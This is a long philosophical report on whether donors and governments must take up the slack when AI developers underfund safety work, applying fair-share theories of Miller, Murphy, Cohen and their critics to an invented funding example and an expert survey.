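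Three of the six ties also overlap. A blameworthy party is normally outcome responsible and causally responsible as well, so a careless developer gets three strong ratings for one act, and counting strong ratings would exaggerate the case against it. Miller doesn't count them, but that leaves people with only intuition to rely on when their judgements differ. The ties are also hard to measure. Iwaki thinks it is next to impossible to separate one party's contribution or benefit from everyone else's in the world economy. He hopes that people could settle the matter through global democratic discussion, and suspects they might agree to look mainly at who is able to do what. In AI, the ties are easier to measure for the few companies that train the leading models, but just as hard to measure for users and small shareholders.

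Miller also designed the theory for people who are already suffering, while the worst harms from AI lie in the future. Nobody can yet be to blame for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, or have benefited from it. The simplest way to adapt the theory is to treat the danger itself as the bad situation. People who live above a leaking gas main have a complaint before anything explodes, and the gas company already has a duty to fix the leak. Miller's climate lecture is also about preventing future harm. Any duty to prevent extinction has to apply beforehand, since nobody would be left afterwards to pay or be paid.

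This repair leaves out probability, though. People have a stronger duty to act on a main that will probably explode tonight than on one with a one-in-a-million chance of exploding, but Miller's theory has no rule for adjusting the duty to the probability. Someone has to judge how likely a harm must be before it is wrong to leave people exposed to it.

It may also be unclear whose contribution to a future risk matters. A developer could say that its own models are safe and that the danger comes from the race between companies. In an example from Miller's lecture, ten people crossing a desert have hired one camel to carry all their bags. The first bags do no harm, but the camel will predictably collapse under the ninth. All ten share the responsibility, regardless of who loaded first. Miller contrasts them with early emitters of greenhouse gases, who knew little about global warming and could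 not tell what later generations would do. Someone who studied neural networks in the 1980s was like an early emitter. Today's developers are more like the travellers, because they can all see what the others are adding to the risk.

### What 272 experts think

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked AI specialists who is responsible for addressing the risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Of the 272 people from 37 countries who began the study, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to weapons. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, the experts scored seven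 kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

The makers of general-purpose AI got a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, grouped together in the study, got the same scores for most risks. People affected by AI decisions scored 2 or 3, although the experts thought that they and AI users were the most vulnerable. Suppliers of computing power and data, the group closest to chip makers, scored fairly low despite their strong causal tie to the risks. Saeri and colleagues say that how much responsibility falls on these suppliers depends partly on how people weigh near causes against distant ones, and that more data won't settle the question.

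The experts' answers also bear on whether the danger is serious and remediable enough for Miller's theory to apply. They estimated that if companies and governments take no new precautions, there is a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities will cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate fell to about 12%. Saeri and colleagues note that under many risk-management frameworks, even a 10% risk would be intolerable. They also warn that specialists tend to give higher odds to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

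The survey is weaker evidence about who ought to pay. Each score combined how far an actor should take the lead, how able it is to do so, and how far it causes the harm. A 5 for governments might mean that they should spend more or only that no one else can pass laws. The experts also rated responsibility for addressing a risk, which is different from responsibility for paying. A regulator can be primarily responsible for setting a standard while companies pay to meet it. None of the seven kinds of actor was a donor or an investor, and the experts did not have to say who should step in if developers did too little.

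Experts know better than most people which actors could reduce a risk and whose decisions create it, so their agreement on those points is good evidence. Their views on who has the obligation are moral opinions, and Saeri and colleagues accept that disagreements about responsibility are mostly about values. Still, developers would find it hard to argue that the main responsibility lies elsewhere when people who know the industry so consistently assign it to them.

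### Can "the AI industry" owe anything?

So far, this report has treated "developers" as a single party that owes a share. Collins thinks this is a mistake, and that it runs through much of the debate on taking up the slack. She argues that a duty is a duty to do something, and only agents can do things. A group is an agent if it has its own way of making decisions, distinct from its members' decisions, as an airline or a state does. "Polluters", "the affluent" and "the international community" don't, so they can't act or have duties, and there are no shares of their duties for anyone to leave undone. On this view, it is a category error to talk of slack in such a group.

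"The AI industry" is a loose group in this sense, so nobody owes the $8 billion in the invented example. Each company has its own duties, and the total they fail to pay does not become a debt for the remaining companies. Each of those only has to ask whether more safety work would be valuable enough, and cheap enough for it, that it ought to do it.

The idea of slack makes sense inside one company. Suppose a company decides to put a tenth of its computing power into safety and gives each research group a quota. If one group ignores its quota and another runs extra safety experiments to make up the difference, the second group has taken up the slack, because the quotas divided a duty the company had.

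Sometimes there are no such quotas and nobody in the company has done anything seriously wrong. The inquiry into the Erebus crash blamed the airline's incompetent procedures more than any individual. Collins calls this a collective duty gap, because the airline owed the victims' families something but no employee had done enough wrong to owe it personally. She fills the gap with the commitments that people make to each other. Suppose Bert and Charles commit to each other to put on free concerts in the town square, and Bert drops his piano on Anne's foot despite being careful. If Bert can't pay her hospital bill, Charles has a duty to help that a stranger in the square doesn't have, because Bert and Charles each agreed to support the other in reasonable pursuit of their shared goal.

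By the same reasoning, the founders and senior staff of an AI company probably have a duty to help repair harm the company does while reasonably pursuing its goals. Its office cleaners probably don't, and Collins takes the same view of people who clean an airline's cabins. This is a reason to expect more from donors who made their fortunes working at an AI developer than from people who bought its shares later. The duty does not cover harm the company causes through recklessness, since Charles would not have to pay if Bert had been careless.

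If an industry body's members only meet to exchange information, Collins would treat it as a loose group. If it has a budget, a voting procedure and the power to set each member's contribution, it could be an agent that owes a sum, and a member that refused to pay would leave slack for the others. Miller similarly wants a climate agreement with a target for each country and an authority that identifies defaulters. The research fund that four AI companies started in 2023 had money, but it did not divide the whole cost of safety among them.

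Companies could then avoid owing shares by never forming a body that could assign them. Collins can reply that each company would still have its own duties. But people can also have fair shares without belonging to an organised group. On a street with no residents' association, each household may still have a duty to clear the snow in front of its house, and everyone can see who hasn't done it. A neighbour who also clears a stretch that another household has neglected is taking up the slack in any ordinary sense. The neighbours need a clear rule for dividing the work, but they don't need an agent with a duty to clear the whole pavement. Collins herself allows readers who reject her distinction to keep speaking of slack in loose groups.

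Collins's argument therefore weakens claims about how much "the industry" owes more than it weakens the idea that each developer owes something. It is still a useful warning for AI, where there is no agreed rule for dividing the work. On her view, donors, who belong to none of these companies, do not take over part of the developers' duty when they pay for neglected safety work. They need only ask whether the work is worth doing and whether it costs more than morality can demand.

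### Backup duties, and governments before donors

A duty to step in when someone else fails is called a backup duty. In *Basic Rights* (1980), Henry Shue argued that every basic right, such as physical security, creates a duty not to deprive people of it, a duty to protect them from others who would, and a duty to aid those who lose it anyway. Much of the duty to aid is a backup duty, because it applies when people have failed in the first two. The duty to protect includes designing institutions that don't give anyone a strong incentive to harm others. For AI, this would mean that developers should not endanger the public, that governments should change the incentives that make underfunding safety profitable, and that others should help if both fail.

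The philosopher Simon Caney distinguishes first-order duty-bearers from the backups who take over when they fail. If the first backup also fails, the duty passes to the next. Williams accepts this but thinks Caney says too little about the order, and proposes his own. The party whose role is to deal with the problem goes first. Those who took part in causing it, including people who benefited, go next, in order of involvement. People who are only able to help go last, with the most effective first. If a building is on fire, the duty falls to the firefighter, then the arsonist, then the strongest passer-by.

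In AI safety, this order puts governments first, then developers, then investors and donors with AI fortunes, and finally ordinary donors. The six ties put developers first. The two rankings are compatible because the party that should act first need not be the one that should pay first. Governments should act first by making developers pay, and should use their own money only as a backup.

Williams weakens his order by counting a bystander who could have stopped a wrong as having taken part in it, though less culpably than the others. A rich foundation that ignored AI risk for years might then move up from last place, and it would be harder to distinguish taking part from merely being able to help.

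He is right, though, to put governments before ordinary donors. Protecting the public is part of a government's job but not a foundation's. A government can also recover the money by taxing the developers, which a donor can't do. Another reason to start with states, Miller argues, is that no one could enforce an emissions agreement that set a target for every individual. He would have each state divide its share of the costs among its citizens and industries, preferably after democratic debate. For AI safety, this would let voters decide how to split the cost between AI companies and everyone else.

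The order in which groups must step in greatly affects how much each one pays. In the invented example, dividing the remainder afresh raised the donors' bill from $0.5 billion to $2 billion. If governments come first, they pay the developers' missing $6 billion on top of their own $1.5 billion, and donors still pay $0.5 billion. If governments cover only $2 billion of the gap, the remaining $4 billion passes to investors, chip makers and donors with AI fortunes before anyone asks ordinary donors for more.

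Governments may be a weak backup, however, because they may well fail for some of the same reasons as developers. Like developers, they compete with each other over AI, and Saeri and colleagues worry that developers under competitive pressure will lobby for weaker rules.

Following a strict order of responsibility also takes time. A bystander on a beach can see within seconds that the lifeguard isn't moving, but a government may take years to decide on a budget and rarely announces that it won't pay. Donors who wait for proof that it has defaulted could pay too late to help, since a test that should come before a model's release does little good afterwards. It seems reasonable for donors to fund urgent work now and leave the rest to governments. Donors can also hand work over later, as Coefficient Giving did when it funded tests that national institutes now use.

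## Why might donors owe no more than their fair share?

Donors who pay for urgent safety work while a government decides what to do may reasonably ask when they have done enough. In the invented example, their fair share is $0.5 billion of the $10 billion of work the world needs each year, and the developers' default leaves $6 billion of it undone. L. Jonathan Cohen, Liam Murphy and David Miller have each argued that people who have done their fair share owe no more, at least in some important sense. They were writing about famine, poverty and rescue, and their reasons differ in ways that matter to donors. On Murphy's view, a donor who stops at a fair share does nothing wrong, while on Miller's the donor may be behaving badly, though not unjustly.

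### Cohen's engineer and helmsman

The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen answered Singer in "Who Is Starving Whom?" (1981). He accepted that people have a duty not to let others die, and that the rich could prevent many deaths by giving until they were nearly poor themselves. But as *Shared Responsibility* (2021), a Pomona College guide for students, explains, Cohen thought a person could fail to prevent a death without *letting* anyone die. In his view, people who have done their fair share let nobody die, even if they could have done more, because it is those who did less than their share who let the deaths happen.

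He illustrates this with a ship. The engineer lets the helmsman steer, and the helmsman lets the ship go off course, but it doesn't follow that the engineer let the ship go off course. In logicians' terms, "letting" is not *transitive*. "Greater than" is transitive, because if A is greater than B and B is greater than C, then A must be greater than C. Pomona College's *Cohen on responsibility* (2013) sets out the reasoning as follows. Singer holds people responsible for making up for others, but they could have that responsibility only if letting were transitive. Since letting isn't transitive, they don't have that responsibility.

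In the case of AI, developers let the $6 billion of work go undone, and donors let developers set their own budgets, if only because donors can't stop them. It doesn't follow that donors let the work go undone.

Cohen's logic is right, but it isn't enough to support his conclusion. It shows that donors don't become responsible merely because developers are. Donors might still be responsible for some other reason, such as having the money to fix the problem. Similarly, a ship's engineer who sees rocks ahead and can reach a second wheel, but does nothing, may well have let the ship run aground.

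Cohen also thinks it is unfair to burden people with duties others have shirked, and he worries that requiring the willing to cover for the unwilling would tempt people to do nothing. When people die in a famine, he blames only those who gave nothing, not those who gave only their tithe. DiGiovanni (2012), in *Against Collective Consequentialism*, replies that both groups could share the blame.

The argument assumes that everyone starts in the same moral position, with no special excuses and no great differences in their ability to help. That isn't true of AI, and the differences mostly favour the donors, because the developers created the danger as well as neglecting it.

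Cohen thinks people should sometimes do somewhat more than their fair share, but should not accept an open-ended commitment to do so. If two people come across two drowning children and one of them runs away, he agrees that the other can't save one child and leave. Donors who had given their $0.5 billion might therefore owe another $20 million to keep a team of testers together after its main funder pulled out, but they would not owe a standing promise to pay whatever the developers don't. One worry, which Pomona College puts to its students, is that anyone who allows such exceptions may end up with Singer's position.

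### Murphy's limit on sacrifice

Liam Murphy set out his view in a 1993 article, "The Demands of Beneficence", and then in a book. He begins with the familiar objection that Singer's principle is too demanding. For instance, a student choosing between law school and philosophy would have to choose law, join the highest-paying firm and give away most of their salary.

Murphy (2000) argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* that principles like Singer's are unfair to the people who follow them when most people don't. He thinks critics who object that these principles demand too much have misidentified the problem, because any moral theory can demand a great deal in bad enough circumstances. American parents with a chronically ill child and no health insurance may have to take whatever job covers the medical bills, and someone whom a murderous regime orders to cooperate may have to flee or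 accept death. Murphy's remedy is to treat beneficence as a project that people carry out together, rather than an aim that each person has alone.

He builds this into his compliance condition, which DiGiovanni quotes in full. The condition applies to "agent-neutral" principles, which give everyone the same aim. Such a principle should not demand more of people when others are expected to comply less. Its demands on a person under partial compliance "should not exceed what they would be" under "full compliance from now on", with "all other aspects of her situation remaining the same".

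DiGiovanni breaks the resulting duty into three steps. A donor first imagines a world in which everyone does their part, then works out how well off the donor would be in it. Finally, the donor does as much good as possible in the actual world without ending up worse off than in the imagined one.

So Murphy limits how much donors must sacrifice, but not which work they can be required to fund. If developers paid their $8 billion, donors might sensibly spend their $0.5 billion on scholarships for young researchers, because the developers would already be paying for outside testing. If the developers don't pay, testing may be more useful, in which case Murphy would require donors to fund that instead. They would then be doing some of the developers' work at no extra cost to themselves, and the scholarships would go unfunded.

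Stating the limit in terms of well-being causes a problem peculiar to shared dangers. Donors would also be safer if the developers paid, so someone could argue that the developers' failure to pay has already made donors worse off than they would be under full compliance, and that donors therefore owe nothing. Murphy can't mean this. The words "all other aspects of her situation remaining the same" suggest that the comparison should cover only what donors give up, which is $0.5 billion whether or not the developers pay.

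DiGiovanni tests the limit with another pair of drowning children. A passer-by wades in and saves one, ruining a pair of shoes, while the stranger who should have saved the other walks off. If the passer-by can save the second child without losing anything more, Murphy's condition doesn't excuse leaving the child to drown. But suppose the passer-by is holding the first child in one arm and can reach the second only with the other, which would ruin an expensive watch. Under full compliance, the passer-by would have lost only the shoes, so by Murphy's condition they need not save the second child. DiGiovanni considers this a reason to reject the condition.

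Murphy's readers disagree about whether he would accept this result. Horton's *Fairness and Fair Shares* (2011) takes him to set an absolute limit, so that the rescuer need not save the second child. Kugelberg and Stemplowska think he may exempt some special emergencies, but not ones that keep recurring. The disagreement makes little difference to AI safety, which needs money every year. But AI safety does have a counterpart to the shoes. If a foundation has already paid for a set of safety tests, letting a defaulting developer use them costs almost nothing, and Murphy's condition would give no reason to refuse.

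### How past defaults can raise a fair share

The words "from now on" mean that donors are to imagine that everyone will comply in the future, not that everyone always has. So if earlier defaults have left more work to do today, everyone's share of today's work goes up.

Suppose half of the work left undone each year has to be done the next year, on top of the usual $10 billion. Suppose also that developers keep paying $2 billion a year, while governments and donors always pay their full shares, 15% and 5% of the new total. The table gives the amounts in billions of dollars.

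| Year | Work needed | Developers pay | Governments pay | Donors pay | Work left undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 13 | 2 | 1.95 | 0.65 | 8.40 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 2 | 2.13 | 0.71 | 9.36 |
| Long run | 15 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 10.00 |

The donors' bill rises by half and then stays there. They never pay the developers' share of any year's work, but they do pay a twentieth of the extra work that the developers' earlier failures created. (Kugelberg and Stemplowska read Murphy as fixing everyone's share at a single moment, which would rule out these increases. The phrase "from now on" seems to let the moment move.)

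### Is it unfair to ask for more?

Murphy doubts that his own complaint is about unfairness in the ordinary sense. A principle like Singer's requires everybody, including the people who ignore it, to do their own share plus some of the share of anyone who defaults. Since it treats everyone alike, he says, it isn't unfair in the way that a principle with different rules for different people would be.

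Horton disagrees, and his example is convincing. A prisoner agrees to do a month of extra work for extra rations. At the end of the month, the warden tells him that he must work another month to get them. When the prisoner complains, the warden replies that he treats every prisoner this way. That doesn't excuse him, because people should keep their agreements, and breaking them with everyone is unfair to everyone. Similarly, fairness requires sharing the burden of a common task among all who *should* contribute, not only those who do. A principle that makes willing contributors also cover the others' shares is therefore unfair, even if it applies to everyone.

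Treating this as a matter of fairness also lets Horton avoid the pond problem, because unfairness comes in degrees and other considerations can outweigh it. If saving the second child would only wet the rescuer's sleeve, the unfairness is tiny compared with the child's life. If the extra sacrifice is large, the unfairness may outweigh even a great benefit to others.

This is probably the most defensible form of the fair-share view. It gives donors a stronger objection the further a request exceeds their fair share. If that share is $0.5 billion, the objection to giving $0.6 billion is weak when the extra $0.1 billion would pay for important work, but the objection to giving $6.5 billion is much stronger. The strength of the objection would also depend on what the donor has to give up. A foundation that has to give its money away anyway loses no comforts by giving more to AI safety, though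 its other causes lose the money.

*The limits of nonideal duties*, a forthcoming paper, defends this view, arguing that three common objections to fair shares fail against Murphy's account. On its reading of Murphy, fair shares may create duties to third parties at least as extensive as those his critics support.

### Miller's donors have paid their debt

Miller sets up the problem more strictly than the others do. He assumes that everyone knows their fair share and that taking up the slack would not be too costly, so the only question left is whether it is just to expect people to do so.

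He argues that the duty to protect the victims falls first on the whole group of possible helpers. The group can't make decisions as a group, so it can act on this duty only if the duty is divided into individual ones. An agreed division of the work gives each member a definite share, which they owe as a matter of justice.

Miller then argues that anyone who has done that share has met the obligation. Leaving the remaining victims unprotected is an injustice, but he calls it "the responsibility of the non-compliers, and only theirs". If the fallen tree blocks nine of the ten adults from the pond, nobody is responsible for the children they would have saved. But if the nine choose to walk away, they are responsible, and Miller thinks that passing their duty to the tenth adult would treat them as if they, like the tree, could not be held responsible. In the invented example, donors owe $0.5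 billion as a matter of justice. Once they have paid it, the missing $6 billion is an injustice that the developers are committing.

He concedes, however, that donors who have paid their share still have a humanitarian duty to help people in dire need if they can do so at reasonable cost, though nobody may enforce it. People left in danger have their main complaint against the developers, but they also have a secondary one against donors who could have helped and didn't. So a rich foundation that stops at its share while people are in serious danger could be selfish, even though it isn't unjust.

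The fair-share limit also doesn't apply to a team whose members have committed to a task together. If five people promise to carry an injured climber down a mountain and one gives up, the other four can't stop because each has done a fifth of the work. Similarly, suppose five foundations jointly promise a university that they will fund a safety laboratory for ten years. If one drops out, the other four owe the laboratory its whole budget as a matter of justice. Donors who happen to fund the same field have made no such promise. The AI companies' 2023 research fund would count as a team only if its members had agreed to finish some task regardless of who left.

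### Where Murphy and Miller part company

| Question | Murphy | Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Do donors owe anything beyond $0.5 billion? | Nothing that costs them more | Yes, a humanitarian duty, if the cost is reasonable |
| Can people at risk complain about donors who stop there? | No | Yes, though mainly about the developers |
| May anyone force donors to give more? | Not in the name of beneficence | No |

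Miller and Murphy therefore disagree mostly about voluntary giving. Anyone trying to persuade donors to give more than their share can appeal to duty if Miller is right, but only to generosity if Murphy is.

Taxes are a harder case. On Miller's view, the state may make developers pay their $8 billion because that is a duty of justice, and for the same reason it may raise its own $1.5 billion whatever voters want. If it can't or won't make the developers pay, it might consider taxing everyone else for the missing $6 billion. But filling that gap would be a humanitarian duty, and Miller thinks governments should consult citizens' preferences about those.

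Miller (2007) considers a similar problem in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, where he asks whether a state may make its citizens pay, and its soldiers risk their lives, to stop a massacre abroad. A majority can usually impose costs on a minority that voted against them, but he is less sure that this holds when the purpose is to protect foreigners. He concludes that states must keep the right to decide case by case. In some disasters there will be a "protection gap", in which the victims may legitimately demand help and everyone who could give it may legitimately refuse because the cost is too great, either in itself or compared with what others are bearing.

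The fair-share limit is bleak for people in another country's civil war, but less so for people at risk from AI, because many of them are the taxpayers' fellow citizens. Miller regards protecting its citizens' basic rights as one of a state's primary functions. So a government can't refuse to pay for safety tests that protect its own public on the ground that a company should have paid. The limit matters more when a small country has to decide whether to fund safety research for the whole world because larger countries won't.

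Murphy would probably reach much the same result by a different argument. His condition limits what beneficence can demand, so beneficence alone couldn't justify taxing people who have already done their share. A government would need another reason, and protecting its own citizens is an obvious one.

### An argument nobody seems to have made about AI

No one appears to have published the claim that donors need not cover what AI companies should pay. Blomquist and colleagues come fairly close when they warn that making safety everybody's responsibility could weaken the accountability of leading developers, but they don't conclude that donors may stop giving at some point. Jones asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research, which concerns who should pay rather than who is excused. Appeals to donors don't usually address the point either. Coefficient Giving's 2025 appeal for other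 funders to join it, for example, stressed how much good their grants could do.

Applying Cohen, Murphy and Miller to AI is therefore this report's own reasoning, and it is difficult because Miller stipulates that there is no dispute over each party's fair share. His argument depends heavily on this, because agreed shares turn a vague collective duty into specific duties that each person can fulfil. In the 2007 paper, he describes two ways of settling who in particular should help. An authority can assign tasks, like a police officer who arrives where someone has collapsed and tells each bystander what to do. Or people can share a norm about who should act. AI safety has no such authority and, so far, no such norm.

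A donor could make an honest estimate of their share instead. But everyone has an interest in estimating low, and the range of possible estimates is very wide. Suppose donors owe a twentieth of the total, as in the invented example. If the world needs $10 billion of safety work a year, they owe $0.5 billion. If it needs 1% of American GDP, as Jones's simulations suggest is more likely than not, they owe about $14.5 billion. Even a tenth of that would be more than the roughly $1 billion a year that safety nonprofits are now thought to use. Because the fraction is invented, these figures don't show what donors really owe, but they do show that a donor can fully accept the fair-share view and still have much more to give.

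The view also applies among donors. Suppose the $0.5 billion is divided among ten equally rich foundations, which owe $50 million each, and only two of them pay. Those two may stop at $50 million, just as donors as a whole may stop at $0.5 billion, so donors give only $0.1 billion in total. Something similar may already be happening, since one foundation, Good Ventures, has supplied much of the money for AI safety while most rich people have given nothing. Good Ventures could be well above its fair share even if donors as a group are below theirs.

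### Developers who endanger people are not just failing to help

Murphy's account is about beneficence, the duty to help others. Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain that he contrasts it with duties not to harm. Everyone who is able to help shares the duty to help, whereas each person has the full duty not to harm anyone. For example, a driver's duty to brake at a crossing isn't a share of a larger project of keeping pedestrians alive.

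A developer that releases a dangerous model without proper testing looks more like the driver than like the adult who leaves the pond. If so, most of its $8 billion was the developer's own obligation, like paying to maintain a car's brakes, rather than its share of a common task.

Donors never shared the developers' duty, so they can hardly owe any part of it. But this also removes some of the protection that Murphy's condition gave them. The condition forbids a principle to ask more of people because others fail to comply with *that same principle*, and developers who endanger the public are breaking a different one. Their failure leaves people in danger, as a flood or an earthquake would, and the duty of beneficence then applies to those people as it does to anyone else in need.

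In the invented example, the developers' unpaid $6 billion would become a new common task. All the parties able to help should share it, including the developers, who now have a duty to help as well as a duty not to harm. If they divide it in the old proportions, developers owe $4.8 billion, governments $0.9 billion and donors $0.3 billion. The developers will presumably default on that too. Unlike the first default, this one is a failure of beneficence, so Murphy's condition applies and donors need not cover it. Donors owe $0.8 billion in total, which is more than their original share but far less than $6.5 billion.

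Miller's own account of human rights has a similar structure. States have the primary duty to protect their citizens, and when a state fails, he says, someone has to make "a further assignment of remedial responsibility" to outsiders. The outsiders may refuse to do more than their fair share of the new task, but they still have a share despite the state's failure. If developers' duty not to endanger the public is like a state's duty to protect its citizens, donors can't use the developers' default as a reason to do nothing.

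## Why do others say the slack must be taken up?

Several philosophers think Murphy and Miller are too lenient with donors who stop at their fair share. These critics deny that other people's failure to do their share is normally enough reason to refuse to help. They accept that a rescuer may refuse when the sacrifice is too great, and they don't believe that people must always do as much good as possible. They were writing about poverty, refugees and drowning children, so applying their arguments to AI companies and foundations goes beyond what they published.

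### The child needs help either way

Suppose two adults come across two drowning children, and one adult walks away. The philosopher Garrett Cullity holds that the adult who stays has the same reason to save the second child as if nobody else had ever been there: "he desperately needs it, and I could easily help". Stemplowska (2019) quotes and builds on this argument in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*. She thinks that when people are in dire need, solving the problem comes before sharing the work fairly, so fairness can be a reason to choose one way of rescuing everyone over another, but not a reason to leave someone in the water.

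Stemplowska points out that other people's wrongdoing often changes our duties. It is fine to pass a thirsty person a glass of water, but not if you have just seen someone poison it. Decent people also think they should help children orphaned by murder as readily as children orphaned by illness. If wrongdoing never gave anyone else new duties, nobody would have to help the victims of theft or war. Hardly anyone would have to do anything about AI either, since most of the danger comes from companies' choices.

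Kugelberg and Stemplowska make a similar point with an example of ten patients who have rabies. Five caught it by chance from an infected dog, and the other five were infected by someone using a sick dog. The second five were also wronged, but doctors should give all ten an equal chance of timely treatment.

Defenders of fair shares can accept most of this. Miller agrees that the adult who stays ought to save the second child if the sacrifice is reasonable, and denies only that anyone may force them to. Murphy can agree that everyone should help children orphaned by murder. In his view, helping them is a new common task, so everybody's share goes up. He objects only to requiring people to also do the shares of those who don't help.

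So the poisoned glass and the orphans don't settle the argument with Murphy. He and Cullity disagree about whose duty it is to help. Cullity thinks the child's need gives each adult a reason to act, while Murphy thinks it gives the group a task, of which each adult owes only a part. Cullity's view seems more natural at the pond, where few people would think about a group before wading in. Murphy's is more plausible for a large, permanent problem such as world poverty, which no individual could solve.

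Murphy's complaint about unfairness can also be made on behalf of people in desperate need. According to *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008), a post on a philosophy blog, they shouldn't have to suffer for others' moral failings any more than donors should, and they would suffer far more. When others default, a donor who stops at a fair share leaves the burden with the people least able to bear it.

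### When does anyone divide the work?

The claim that each adult's share is one child depends on when we count the adults and children. Kugelberg and Stemplowska ask which moment we should choose if one adult reaches the pond at 10.05, another arrives twenty seconds later, and so on. The first adult's share is ten children at 10.05, five when the second adult arrives, and one when the tenth does. Nothing about the situation makes any of these moments the right time to count.

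Looking for a time when everybody was doing their duty would not help either. Stemplowska says that nobody could identify such a time, and that looking for one would be odd anyway, since many problems exist only because somebody did wrong. Murphy accepts that the starting point may be arbitrary. He thinks that the duty belongs to the group, so no individual can owe anything until the duty has been divided.

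AI raises the same difficulty. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so a division of safety costs made in 2020 would have assigned nothing to the company or to anyone who has since become rich from its stock.

One possible answer is that shares depend on who *can* help, regardless of who *does*. Everyone's share then changes when new adults arrive or new companies start up, but not when an adult walks off, because that adult still owes a child help. This removes the arbitrariness, but after ten minutes the adult who left is too far away to help, just like someone stuck behind the fallen tree. The answer therefore works only if it matters why someone can't help, and Cullity and Stemplowska deny that it does.

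Stemplowska's other argument, which she credits to Victor Tadros, starts from someone doing more than their share. Suppose that one of the ten adults saves all ten children with no noticeable sacrifice. If each adult's duty is fixed from the start, the other nine still have a duty to save one child each, although there are no children left to save. She calls this bizarre. She argues that saying the duties lapse because nobody can fulfil them concedes her point, since each person's duty then depends on what is left to do after others have acted. The nine cannot owe the rescuer compensation instead, because the rescuer sacrificed nothing, and in any case their duty was to the children.

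This is a strong objection to shares that never change. Murphy's condition, however, requires only that demands on a person "should not exceed" what they would be if everyone complied, so a person's duty can fall to zero when someone else does the work. But then he has to explain why other people's conduct can reduce a duty and never increase it. Fairness doesn't explain this very well. If one adult saves ten children, the work is divided about as unfairly as it could be, yet the rescue still cancels the other adults' duties to the children.

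### Whom does a defaulter wrong?

The philosopher Anja Karnein argues that what people owe to victims is separate from their relationship with others who share the duty. She accepts that taking up the slack can be unfair and that the defaulters remain responsible for what they failed to do, but she thinks that in many circumstances there is a duty to do it anyway. If a house is on fire and one neighbour refuses to help, the others have good reason to be angry with him, but their anger doesn't justify to the owner their letting the house burn.

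Miller would reply that the two matters can't be separated so easily, because a donor's duty of justice to the victims is itself a fraction of what the group owes them. Karnein can explain the fractions differently. At first, each of the ten adults has to save only one child because the others will save the rest, just as nobody needs to call an ambulance that is already on its way.

Finley sides with Karnein and calls what defaulters do *burden dumping*. He imagines that he and another person could each easily save one of two drowning children, but he does nothing and the other person only just manages to save both. On his view, he has wronged the child he should have saved, even though she survived, and the other rescuer, who had to do his work. Murphy and Cohen blame the unfairness on any moral principle that tells people to take up the slack, but Finley blames the person who left the slack.

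Defaulters might say that their own default made no difference to anyone. In Finley's example, six children are drowning, and three adults, Smith, Jones and Finley himself, can each save two easily and three at most. Finley saves three, while Smith and Jones save none. Jones points out that if she had helped and Smith hadn't, Finley would still have had to save three, so she didn't add to his burden. Smith says the same.

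Two AI developers could both use this excuse. Suppose each owes half of the $8 billion in the running example but pays only $1 billion, leaving it $3 billion short. Donors respond by giving as much as they can, which is $2 billion on top of their $0.5 billion share. If only one developer had paid in full, the gap would still have been $3 billion, and donors would still have had to give as much as they could. Each company can therefore truthfully say that paying its share wouldn't have saved donors any money. But if both had paid, donors could have stopped at $0.5 billion. Finley answers that each defaulter helps to impose the burden if the defaults together are enough to impose it and each defaulter had a fair opportunity to do better. Both developers have therefore treated the donors unfairly.

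His account is more lenient toward people who help elsewhere. If Italy is rescuing migrants at sea and Bulgaria is rescuing them on land, France can do its part by helping Bulgaria, and Italy then has no complaint against it. In the same way, someone who gives generously to malaria charities has not shifted a burden onto AI safety donors, while someone equally rich who gives to nothing has. In *Should We Take Up the Slack?*, Fukuma (2022) asks whether people must give more to fight poverty because billionaires don't give. Developers have less choice, because giving to malaria charities doesn't make up for endangering the public.

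So a person can have a duty to do something and be right to resent having to do it. In *Objectionable Obligations*, Moreau (2024) asks whether this is possible in general. Karnein's and Finley's views imply that it is.

### Owen's swimming spot

David Owen (2018) rejects Miller's claim that a state which has taken in its fair share of refugees has no further duty of justice to them. He thinks Miller's argument is invalid because a duty to put right an injustice is a duty to act effectively, and doing a fair share may not be enough for that.

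He gives the example of Fred, who owes George a remedy and needs a partner to provide it. Fred chooses Alf, who is notoriously unreliable, over Bert, who usually keeps his word. Alf doesn't do his part. Although Fred did his half of the work, he hasn't done all he owed George, because he should have chosen better. A government is in much the same position as Fred if it leaves safety testing to the voluntary promises of a company with a poor record of keeping them.

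Owen also thinks the pond is a misleading comparison, because refugees arrive every year. He prefers the example of a neighbourhood with a river bend where unsupervised children regularly drown. The neighbours could train every adult as a lifesaver, draw up a rota and penalise anyone who doesn't turn up, but they choose not to. One day three children are drowning, Bert won't help, and Charlie hasn't come. Alf can't say that one child is his share, because he belongs to the community that decided not to make Bert and Charlie do theirs.

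This argument applies better to governments than to donors. Governments can make developers pay and mostly haven't, so they are partly to blame for the $6 billion gap. A foundation cannot tax anyone. It can only press for laws, and some foundations may not do much of that.

Stemplowska agrees with Owen about refugees but thinks he overstates the duty to take up slack. A university faculty has a collective duty to mark exams, and parents may have one to leave a school tidy after an event, but she doubts that the diligent members of either group must do the lazy ones' work. She thinks the duty to take up slack comes from people's dire need. If it came from belonging to a community, people would owe it to the other members and not to the victims. On her view, donors might have to replace a missing test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but not a missing conference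 on AI ethics. So the slack that anyone must take up could be much less than $6 billion.

Owen and Stemplowska also answer Miller's complaint that passing the work to others treats defaulters like the fallen tree. They reply that "responsible" can mean either reliable or accountable. A bank that sets money aside for bad debts doesn't expect every borrower to be reliable, but it still holds them all accountable for what they owe. Donors can likewise plan for developers' failure to pay without excusing it.

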